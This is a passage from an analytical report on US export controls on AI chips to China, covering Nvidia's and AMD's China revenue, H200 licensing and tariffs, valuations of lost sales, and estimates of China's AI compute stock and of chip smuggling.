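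In August 2025 the US government began granting licences for the H20. *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Nvidia had shipped none to Chinese customers in the quarter to July. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company could sell as much as $5 billion of them in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased. It sold $50 million, or 1% of that. Kress blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China for the missing orders, according to Storyboard18's *Nvidia records $57 billion Q3 revenue, quieting AI bubble concerns* (2025). Nvidia said in a later filing that the Chinese government had restricted the sales.

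The cost of the American rules to Nvidia is harder to estimate from August 2025 onwards. Before then, the licence requirement was enough to explain the missing H20 sales. Afterwards, the US government allowed some sales but the Chinese government discouraged them, so lifting the American restriction alone would have recovered little. China's policy may itself be partly a response to years of American controls, in which case those controls still caused some of the later loss.

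### Revenue from Chinese customers

*Segment Information*, part of Nvidia's annual report, breaks down revenue by where customers are headquartered. The table also includes the latest half-year. Nvidia's financial years end in late January.

| Period | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
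| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the year after the October 2023 rules, when it was selling the H20. That revenue fell by about a fifth in the year the US imposed a licence requirement on the H20. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell by more than half, mostly because sales elsewhere grew so fast.

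These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, including chips for video games, so they are a poor measure of AI chips going to China. In the quarter to July 2026, the company received $7.9 billion in revenue from Chinese customers. Shipments of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20) to China came to less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, so at least $7 billion came from other products.

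Gaming and workstation chips, which Nvidia can still ship to China, account for some of this revenue. But Nvidia's worldwide revenue from products outside data centres was only $7.2 billion. Unless Chinese companies bought nearly all of those products, they must also have bought data-centre products other than licensed Hopper chips, such as networking equipment. Some of the purchases may have been for customers elsewhere, because Nvidia classifies sales by the direct buyer, which can be a server maker or a distributor. The filing doesn't break the $7.9 billion down further.

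### H200 approvals and deliveries

H200 licences began in February 2026, under the case-by-case policy published in January. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the first detailed figures. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Chinese companies sought 3.4 million Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, account for 31% of the approved chips.

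A licence lets a company sell up to a set number of chips but doesn't oblige anyone to buy them. By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s but had received none. In July, a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the committee's records read "Approved, not shipped".

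Nvidia's revenue gives a rough upper limit on its deliveries. The company sold under $0.9 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to July and $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, for a total of less than $3.3 billion. At an illustrative price of $25,000 per chip, that is at most 132,000 chips, or 15% of the number approved. At $15,000, it is at most 220,000 chips, or 25%. AMD's deliveries would add to these totals.

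Part of the gap comes from the American conditions on sales. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product before export. The number of chips sold to China also can't exceed half the number sold in the United States, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

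Beijing was probably the bigger obstacle. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had already recorded all those sales, its $3.3 billion would come to at most $5,500 per chip, but H200s normally sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales, or the reported number of chips is too high.

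Nvidia also booked a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of its 2027 financial year. After that, it shipped only a fraction of the chips that its licences allowed.

Sales then rose sharply before they ended. On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales made up about 2% of revenue for the quarter. She also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. She gave no reason. The scandal over Huang and the pressure from Congress are plausible explanations, so export rules may not have caused the halt.

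### The government's 25%

The US government takes its share of H200 sales through a 25% tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the licences require an inspection in the United States before the chips go to China, and Nvidia pays the tariff when they enter the United States. CBS News gives the government's share as 15%, which was the figure in the H20 deal of August 2025. Gordon reports that the government had not put the H20 deal into a regulation.

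The 25% tariff has a large effect on profit. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $100 and it costs $25 to make, which gives the company's usual gross margin of about 75%. If customs officials value the chip at its selling price, the tariff adds $25 to the cost and the margin falls to 50%. If they value it at $60, the tariff adds $15 and the margin falls to 60%.

To keep earning $75 on a chip valued at its selling price, Nvidia would have to charge P such that

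P − 0.25 × P − 25 = 75,

which gives P = $133. The buyer would have to pay a third more. Nvidia reports that it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers, and in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) Kress confirmed that Hopper shipments were lowering the company's gross margin. The effect on the whole company was small. A tariff of 25% on $2.4 billion is $0.6 billion, or half a percentage point of the quarter's revenue.

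The tariff also makes it less attractive to reserve factory capacity for China. When Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a production slot that earns a 50% margin in China might earn 75% elsewhere. Low deliveries to China may therefore be partly due to Nvidia choosing to sell elsewhere, even where both governments would have allowed more.

### AMD and equipment makers

AMD's accounts show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its MI308 came under the licence requirement at the same time as the H20, and the company booked about $800 million in charges in the second quarter of 2025, roughly 10% of its revenue for the quarter and the same proportion as at Nvidia. These charges were estimates, and a later change of policy partly undid them. In the last quarter of 2025, AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China under licence and reversed about $360 million of the charges because it had found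 buyers for chips it had written off.

Equipment makers' sales to China rose after the controls began. Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chipmaking equipment, took 28% of its revenue from China in the financial year that ended in October 2022, the month of the first broad controls. The share was 37% two years later, then fell to 30% the following year. At ASML, China's share of machine sales rose from 29% in 2023 to 41% in 2024. Chinese factories were buying the machines that the rules still allowed, partly to build up stocks before the rules tightened. Much of the increase was probably buying brought forward from later years, so these companies' 2024 revenue alone does not show that export controls help sales.

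Applied Materials also gave a rare estimate of a single rule's cost. In October 2025 it told investors that extending the Entity List to listed companies' subsidiaries would cut its revenue by about $600 million, or about 2%, over the next financial year. The government suspended the rule a month later, so nobody could check the forecast against results.

### What the direct sales were worth

Nvidia's accounts allow an estimate of what its direct AI-chip sales to China were worth to shareholders. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion, so it kept about 67% of revenue after running costs. Tax at 16.5%, its rate in the first half of the year, reduces that to 56% of revenue.

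If the company had gone on selling $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China every quarter, it would have sold $9.6 billion a year. At the average margin, that is

$9.6 billion × 0.56 = $5.4 billion

of yearly profit. If the tariff takes 25% of the price, the margin after tax falls to 35% and the profit to $3.4 billion.

A stream of profit is worth some multiple of one year's earnings. At the closing price on 16 November, Nvidia was worth about 14 times its annual profit, estimated as four times the latest quarter's. A multiple of 5 would suit profit from sales that Chinese chips will soon replace, and 30 would suit profit from sales that investors expect to grow for a long time.

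| Yearly profit | Worth at 5 times | Worth at 15 times | Worth at 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion (no tariff) | $27 billion | $81 billion | $162 billion |
| $3.4 billion (full tariff) | $17 billion | $51 billion | $102 billion |

Nvidia lost roughly $160 billion of market value on 16 November. Valued at 15 times earnings, all of its licensed sales to China were worth between a third and a half of that. They were worth the whole amount only under the most generous assumptions, with no tariff and a multiple of 30.

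Even this comparison probably gives the direct sales too much weight. The rule that went on display that day did not end H200 licensing, and Kress announced the end of shipments a day later. Investors were probably not counting on those sales, since Nvidia's forecasts still left them out. Much of the $160 billion loss also came from the fall in the whole market. Measured against the S&P 500, Nvidia's abnormal loss was between 0.3% and 2.2%, or $12 billion to $86 billion.

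### Sales to data centres abroad

If investors did react to the rule, they were more likely thinking about data centres outside China that rent to Chinese companies. According to The Vanguard USA, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year. That is roughly five or six times the yearly rate of licensed Hopper sales.

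Nvidia doesn't publish a figure for these sales, and the geographical tables in its accounts can't provide one. Until the autumn of 2025 the company classified revenue by where it sent the invoice. On that basis Singapore looked like one of its largest markets. Gordon reports that in the quarter to July 2025 customers billed in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion, more than a fifth of revenue, and that China accounted for $2.8 billion.

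Nvidia said in its filing that products billed to Singapore were "almost always shipped elsewhere", and that customers based in the United States accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre computing revenue billed there. Large companies often handle invoices centrally in one country and install the equipment in another, so the Singapore figure alone does not support some readers' inference that chips were leaking to China.

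Nvidia then switched to assigning revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. For the same quarter, this raises revenue from China to $4.0 billion. Revenue from everywhere outside the United States, Taiwan and China totals less than $1 billion, so almost all of Singapore's $10.1 billion has moved to other lines. Comparing China's old figures with its new ones therefore shows a jump that comes only from the change of method.

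The new method still doesn't capture rentals. Suppose a Taiwanese company builds servers with Nvidia chips and sells them to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents them to a developer in Beijing. Nvidia counts its chip sale as revenue from Taiwan. That revenue tripled in a year, to $27.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026, but it also includes chips in servers bound for Texas or Norway. The filing gives the largest customers' shares of revenue without naming them, and even Nvidia has to estimate what its indirect customers buy.

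There is some evidence that Chinese tenants provided a large share of certain data centres' business. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, reports that Nvidia told its data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to companies from outside China. Nvidia would have little reason to set such a cap if none of its partners were near it. The cap matches the more-than-half test that the Bureau of Industry and Security reads into the 2023 rules.

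The November rule is far stricter than Nvidia's cap. Under the cap, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to a Chinese company. Together, those chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of 77.6 million, more than six times the rule's limit of 12 million.

Kress told analysts that the rule would not affect Nvidia's total revenue, because so many customers were already waiting for chips. The company's forecasts make this plausible. Its revenue for the year to January 2027 should be about $424 billion, including the $130 billion it forecast for the last quarter. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia interim CEO insists it’s ‘business as usual’ after Jensen Huang’s departure* reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the following year from 70% to 75% the day after the rule went on display. That implies revenue of about $741 billion.

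In August, customers' forecasts had pointed to Nvidia's business doubling over that year, to $847 billion. Nvidia didn't expect to be able to meet $106 billion of that demand. Even if the rule removed $62 billion of the unmet demand, $44 billion would remain, and every chip would still have a buyer. This assumes the forecasts were sincere, but customers who expect a shortage often order more than they need. Some of the demand in August may also have come from the data centres that the rule now affects.

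The gap between Jefferies and Kress greatly affects the valuation. At a margin of 56%, losing $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue would cut annual profit by $25 billion to $35 billion. That lost profit is worth about $125 billion to $175 billion at 5 times earnings, close to what Nvidia lost on 16 November, and $375 billion to $525 billion at 15 times. If other buyers take all the chips at the same price, Nvidia loses none of this profit.

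Nvidia has also taken on some of the risk that data centres can't find tenants. In 2026 it began promising selected cloud companies that it would buy capacity they failed to rent to others. These commitments stood at $36 billion in July and typically last six years. Nvidia doesn't disclose how many of these companies, if any, were counting on Chinese tenants. If some were, a rule that drives those tenants away could leave Nvidia paying for unrented capacity on its own chips.

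### From lost sales to lost research

The chip industry's main economic argument against controls is about research more than this year's profits. Chip companies pay for research out of revenue, so losing Chinese customers would leave them less to spend. Their next products would be worse, and they would lose customers in other countries too. Foreign competitors would gain the revenue and could spend more on research themselves. The controls would then weaken the American lead they are meant to protect.

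Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2020 that American chip companies would lose 16% of their revenue and 8 percentage points of world market share within three to five years if the restrictions then in force continued. Under a complete ban on sales to China, they would lose 37% of revenue and 18 points of market share, enough for South Korea to overtake the United States.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a similar model in 2025. It estimated that fully cutting off chip sales to China would cost American companies about $77 billion of sales in the first year and reduce their research spending by about $14 billion, or 24%. That is 18 cents less research spending for each dollar of lost sales, close to the average share of revenue that the American industry spends on research. The foundation in effect assumed that companies keep that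 share constant when revenue falls and can't replace the Chinese sales.

Nvidia fits neither assumption. Its quarterly revenue rose from $39.3 billion at the start of 2025 to $115.8 billion in October 2026, while China's share of its revenue fell from 19% to 7%. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that its data-centre revenue had grown even in a quarter when sales of the H20 fell by $4 billion. In the quarter to July 2026, it spent $7.1 billion on research and development, 64% more than a year earlier. Most of the increase was for computing power, but pay and benefits also rose by 30%.

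Nvidia's research spending might have grown even faster with Chinese revenue, but there is little sign that the company was short of money for it. In the same quarter, it spent $19.7 billion buying back its own shares, nearly three times its research budget, so it would probably have passed most of any extra Chinese profit to shareholders too.

Nvidia is unusual, though, and the models describe a whole industry. Their largest estimates also assume a complete ban, which the United States has never imposed. A company with thinner margins, a third of its revenue from China and no queue of other buyers might well have to cut research. The suppliers in the New York Fed study failed to replace their lost Chinese customers, and this supports the first step of the argument more strongly than Nvidia's experience counts against it.

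Defenders of the models can also reply that the AI boom has hidden Nvidia's loss, because other buyers have taken every chip it could supply. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Once supply catches up, the loss of the Chinese market will mean unsold chips. Even during the shortage, competition from Chinese buyers might have pushed prices up, so part of Nvidia's loss could be the higher prices it would have charged, which nobody can observe.

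In August 2025 Huang said that China could be a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia that year if the company could offer competitive products there. Nvidia's actual Chinese revenue for the financial year was $19.7 billion, so by that estimate the shortfall was about $30 billion, or 14% of its total revenue. This is an upper estimate. Huang was lobbying to have the controls relaxed, and the figure assumes that Beijing would have welcomed the chips and that Nvidia could have made them without taking supply from other customers.

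Nvidia also claims in its filing that being shut out of China has helped competitors build larger communities of developers and customers. Software written for Huawei's chips makes them more useful to later buyers, including those outside China. If Chinese designers won the whole $30 billion and spent 18% of it on research, their research budgets would grow by $5.4 billion a year. But they can win those sales only if they make enough chips despite the limits on memory and equipment.

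## Estimates of how many AI chips China has

Company accounts show roughly what Nvidia and AMD sold to Chinese customers, but China also gets chips from Huawei, smaller Chinese designers and smugglers. Nobody has published a reliable total, because Chinese companies disclose little about their data centres and smugglers don't report their sales. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures in their chart of the world's large AI computing clusters as lower bounds, because the data covered only verified systems. Analysts therefore estimate the total from sales figures, court cases, customs records and the amount of work Chinese AI does.

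### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

China's stock includes Nvidia chips from 2020, Huawei Ascends and smuggled B200s, so a simple count of chips means little. Analysts restate the mixture as H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. The usual method, which the research group Epoch AI uses, compares peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed).

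The choice of peak speed matters a great deal for the H20.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes per second | 4.0 terabytes per second | 1.19 |

In training, a chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations, so calculation speed is usually the limit, and an H20 is equivalent to about a seventh of an H100. When a model generates an answer, the chip has to reread the model's weights from memory for each new piece of text. The H20 is faster at this for a single user, because it can read 70 gigabytes of weights 57 times a second, compared with 48 times for an H100.

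ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a China technology and policy newsletter, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s. These equal 224,000 H100s by raw speed and 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. Their value for running models is somewhere in between, because operators use each read of a model's weights to serve many users at once, which makes raw speed matter more. Totals in H100-equivalents are therefore a better guide to how much training China can do than to how many users it can serve.

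Huawei's chips are also hard to convert to H100-equivalents. By ChinaTalk's figures, an Ascend 910C equals 0.77 of an H100, but Epoch AI puts the newer Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100, probably because the two chips' ratings use different 8-bit number formats. Counting the 910C as half an H100 would lower China's total by about 174,000 H100-equivalents. Both conversions rely on rated performance, and outsiders have done little testing of how close Huawei's chips come to it in use.

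### Adding up the supply

The ChinaTalk article, which Aqib Zakaria wrote in April 2026, adds up every source of chips he could find.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| **Owned in China** | **1.8 million** | |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
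| **Owned and rented** | **2.8 million** | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

More than a third of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that people often quote as China's total is capacity that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The chips in China come to about 1.8 million. The count doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because the sellers are public companies. H20s make up nearly half of these imports by computing power. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 from Chinese designers. He expects the total to be within a factor of ten of the true number and would be shocked if it were much more accurate.

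Zakaria took his figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei from Epoch AI, so Epoch AI's own count doesn't independently support his estimate. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the beginning of 2024, excluding smuggled and rented chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the underlying sales estimates cover Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but none of the smaller Chinese designers. Without those designers, Zakaria's legal and domestic figures also add up to 1.16 million. An error in Epoch AI's Huawei estimate would appear in both counts.

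China's official figures are a more independent check. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that a Chinese industry conference put the country's AI computing power at 788 exaflops in June 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, measured here at 16-bit precision. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second at that precision, so the official total is about 796,000 H100-equivalents. If China's total grew steadily between Epoch AI's two figures, it would have been about 785,000 on that date. The match is surprisingly close, but it would be weaker evidence if the official total includes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's figures leave out.

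### Working back from demand

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by Nick Corvino, came out a day after Zakaria's article and estimates China's computing power from the work that Chinese AI does. The two writers compared results only after both had finished.

Corvino estimates that running China's AI models takes 237,000 H100-equivalents operating continuously. Business customers account for the largest share, 50,000. He bases that figure on OpenAI's report that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in a year, and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. That is at least 290 trillion tokens, which would take 41,000 H100s a full year to process at 800,000 tokens per chip per hour. He then adds guesses for other American providers and assumes that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. He is least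 sure of the 45,000 he allows for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

Chips that serve users are often idle, for instance at night. Corvino assumes that they work 55% of the time, so China needs

237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000

H100-equivalents to run its models. For training, he starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raises this by half because he suspects underreporting. Extending the estimate to 20 Chinese developers, with allowances for experiments, failed runs and video models, gives 298 million H100-hours a year. He assumes that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, or 2,336 hours, which gives

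298 million ÷ 2,336 = 128,000.

Together these make about 558,000 H100-equivalents, the fewest that could do the work. But China has also bought chips that are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips it has bought are working at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

The result is nearly identical to Zakaria's, but it depends almost entirely on the assumed 20%, which Corvino took from conversations and commonly proposed ranges. Assuming 10% gives a total of 5.6 million, and assuming 30% gives 1.9 million. Any figure between 12% and 31% gives a total within Zakaria's range, so the two methods were likely to agree whether or not either was right.

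The two estimates also may not measure the same thing. Zakaria's 2.8 million includes about a million rented H100-equivalents, while Corvino's 20% applies to chips that China has bought. If Corvino's estimate covers only owned chips, it should be compared with 1.8 million, and the two estimates differ by a million. The 558,000 figure is more useful because it doesn't depend on the 20%. If the workload estimates are roughly right, China owns about three times the minimum number of chips it needs.

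### National shares from customs records

Customs records let analysts look for chips without relying on company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an explorer that combines these records with estimates of domestic production. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. A 10% share of that would be 2 million, close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million for chips in China.

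Epoch AI's and Zakaria's estimates agree partly because of how they were made. Customs officials don't record the chips Huawei sells in China, since those chips never cross a border, so Epoch AI has to add them from production estimates. Chinese designers supply half of Zakaria's total for chips in China, so customs data can test only the other half.

Customs data are also hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that trade codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, so analysts have to infer which shipments contain AI chips. Chips also cross borders inside other products. *How does semiconductor trade work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that the United States recorded only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, when world chip exports were around $800 billion. The US economy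 is about a quarter of the world's, so the country presumably uses far more chips than that, and most of them probably arrive inside phones, computers and servers.

In November 2025 Tao cited an Epoch AI estimate that put China's share of the world total at roughly 15%, rather than 10%. If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, the difference is one million, which is more than the central estimate for all smuggled chips.

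### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Isabel Juniewicz, estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power in China. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered the country. Juniewicz made two calculations, one from chips that went missing outside China and one from chips on sale inside it.

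For the missing chips, she collected a dozen alleged cases from indictments and news investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power:

- In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers in a scheme to divert them to China. Juniewicz counts these as 141,000 H100-equivalents.
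- Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company now on the Entity List, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Juniewicz counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most seem to be powerful recent models.

Neither case proves that so many chips reached China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* distinguishes the $2.5 billion of purchases in the Supermicro case from the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically describe as diverted to China over a few weeks in 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers went there, but gives no total. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Dnews' *Θυγατρική της Alibaba συνδέεται με συμφωνίες δισεκατομμυρίων δολαρίων με τη Megaspeed*, contract records that Reuters obtained show that Megaspeed signed $13.3 billion of deals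 for Nvidia hardware, but not that any of it reached China. The figure of 282,000 would fall to about 60,000 if it included all the smaller cases, but only the $510 million from the Supermicro case and nothing from Megaspeed.

Juniewicz allows for this doubt. She assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of each range and adding 30,000 for the smaller cases gives

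141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000 = 191,000.

She also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, and that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the smuggling. The estimate becomes

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 611,000.

Juniewicz's simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random thousands of times, gives a median of 530,000 for this calculation. The detection rate affects the result most. The same calculation gives 1.5 million at a 10% rate and 191,000 at 80%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Juniewicz bases her 25% partly on tax evasion, where about a quarter of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where about a third are. She argues that investigators catch a larger share of this kind of crime than of drug smuggling, because catching one repeat offender exposes many earlier deals.

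The estimate based on chips on sale in China multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors, and New York Times reporters found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Juniewicz assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Her typical values, about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each, give 117,000 chips. She thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to 143,000. Her 2025 calculation is similar but allows for a few much larger sellers during the months when the United States blocked the H20. This approach gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years combined, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

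Juniewicz then averages random draws from the two calculations, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips, to get the estimate of 660,000. Averaging makes the result look more certain than either calculation alone. The combined range starts at 290,000, although the separate ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000. Independent errors would justify a narrower range, but several cases appear in both calculations. Some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may also be the ones in the Supermicro indictment.

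### Earlier estimates and shared inputs

Early research found much less smuggling. *AI chip smuggling into China*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded that smuggling was limited but could grow. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, later made the first widely used estimate of the total. They put it at 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% range from about 20,000 to 800,000.

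Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 and Juniewicz's of 660,000 both draw on the CNAS work. Zakaria used the 140,000 as his figure for 2024 and built his 2025 estimate on a similar simulation. Juniewicz took her 2024 ranges for sellers and sales largely from CNAS. If CNAS overestimated how many chips a typical seller sells, all three totals are probably too high.

The three estimates also use different units. Zakaria treated each of the 140,000 chips as one H100. Juniewicz calculates that the CNAS estimate equals only 103,000 H100-equivalents, because about a third of the chips were older A100s. Her own total is higher than Zakaria's mainly because she thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

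Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Zakaria's figures give 52%, but his estimate for 2024 came from Grunewald's earlier work, so their agreement is weak evidence for either figure.

### A check from mismatched trade records

Smuggling can also be estimated from trade records, without relying on sellers or court cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI finds this pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The chips would plausibly appear only in Chinese records because selling them isn't illegal in China, so importers have less reason to hide them there.

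In the court cases, servers cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case and about $25,000 in two smaller ones. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap in exports comes to between 128,000 and 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is a fifth to a quarter of Juniewicz's median, and it covers only one country. A total near the bottom of her range is therefore harder to believe, unless Malaysia was the main route.

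Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their expected destination. If a factory in Malaysia ships servers to Hong Kong and a trader there sends them on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Importers' figures also usually include freight and insurance. Neither practice shows whether the chips were restricted or legal, so the mismatch is good evidence of unexplained trade but weaker evidence of how many controlled chips that trade included.

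### Cases and claims since April 2026

Prosecutors and journalists have since reported many more cases:

- In October 2026 American prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers worth more than $300 million.
- Taiwanese prosecutors accuse nine people of arranging exports of 130 servers with B300 chips, 74 of which reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*.
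- Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million in October and linked them to a group behind five attempted shipments, including 72 servers seized in June, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).
- A rack of 72 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's current generation, turned up in a Shanghai data centre. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that its maker had delivered it to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. By the official measure of processing power, it is worth about 246 H100s.

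In the largest new allegation, The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved around 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If the allegation is true and doesn't overlap with the cases Juniewicz collected, it would nearly double the total from those cases, but not necessarily her estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If that estimate is right, finding another 240,000 chips would mainly mean that investigators had detected much more of the smuggling than she assumed.

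Public records show few restricted chips reaching China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted chips. At $25,000 a chip, the shipments would contain about 540 chips, less than a thousandth of Juniewicz's median. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips explicitly named in the available documents.

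The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has published a much higher estimate. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, not counting China-specific models such as the H20. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated the figure in December. Tom's Hardware notes that the firm did not explain how it converted chips into electrical power. If the 1.5 gigawatts is the chips' own rated power, it could mean 2.1 million H200s (2.1 million H100-equivalents) or 1.5 million B200s (3.4 million H100-equivalents). If it also covers the rest of the servers and their cooling, at an illustrative 1.4 kilowatts for each H200, it means only 1.1 million H200s. That would fall inside Juniewicz's range, even though the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of another year, during which more chips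 could have arrived.

### What the counts imply about the rules

One possible counterfactual is that China's computing power would have grown as fast as the world's. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts growth in the world's AI computing power at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If China had kept up with that pace from the beginning of 2024, its 244,000 H100-equivalents would have become

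244,000 × 3.3 × 3.3 = 2.66 million

by the end of 2025, about 13% of the world's 20 million. But the 244,000 already reflects more than a year of controls. China provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2023, which was mostly over when the controls began. A fifth of the world's stock would be 4 million. The table compares both figures with China's stock under different smuggling estimates, leaving out the smaller Chinese designers, which would add about 200,000 to each row.

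| Smuggled by end of 2025 | China's stock | Shortfall from 2.66 million | Shortfall from 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 million | 56% | 71% |
| 290,000 | 1.45 million | 45% | 64% |
| 660,000 | 1.82 million | 32% | 55% |
| 1.6 million | 2.76 million | None | 31% |

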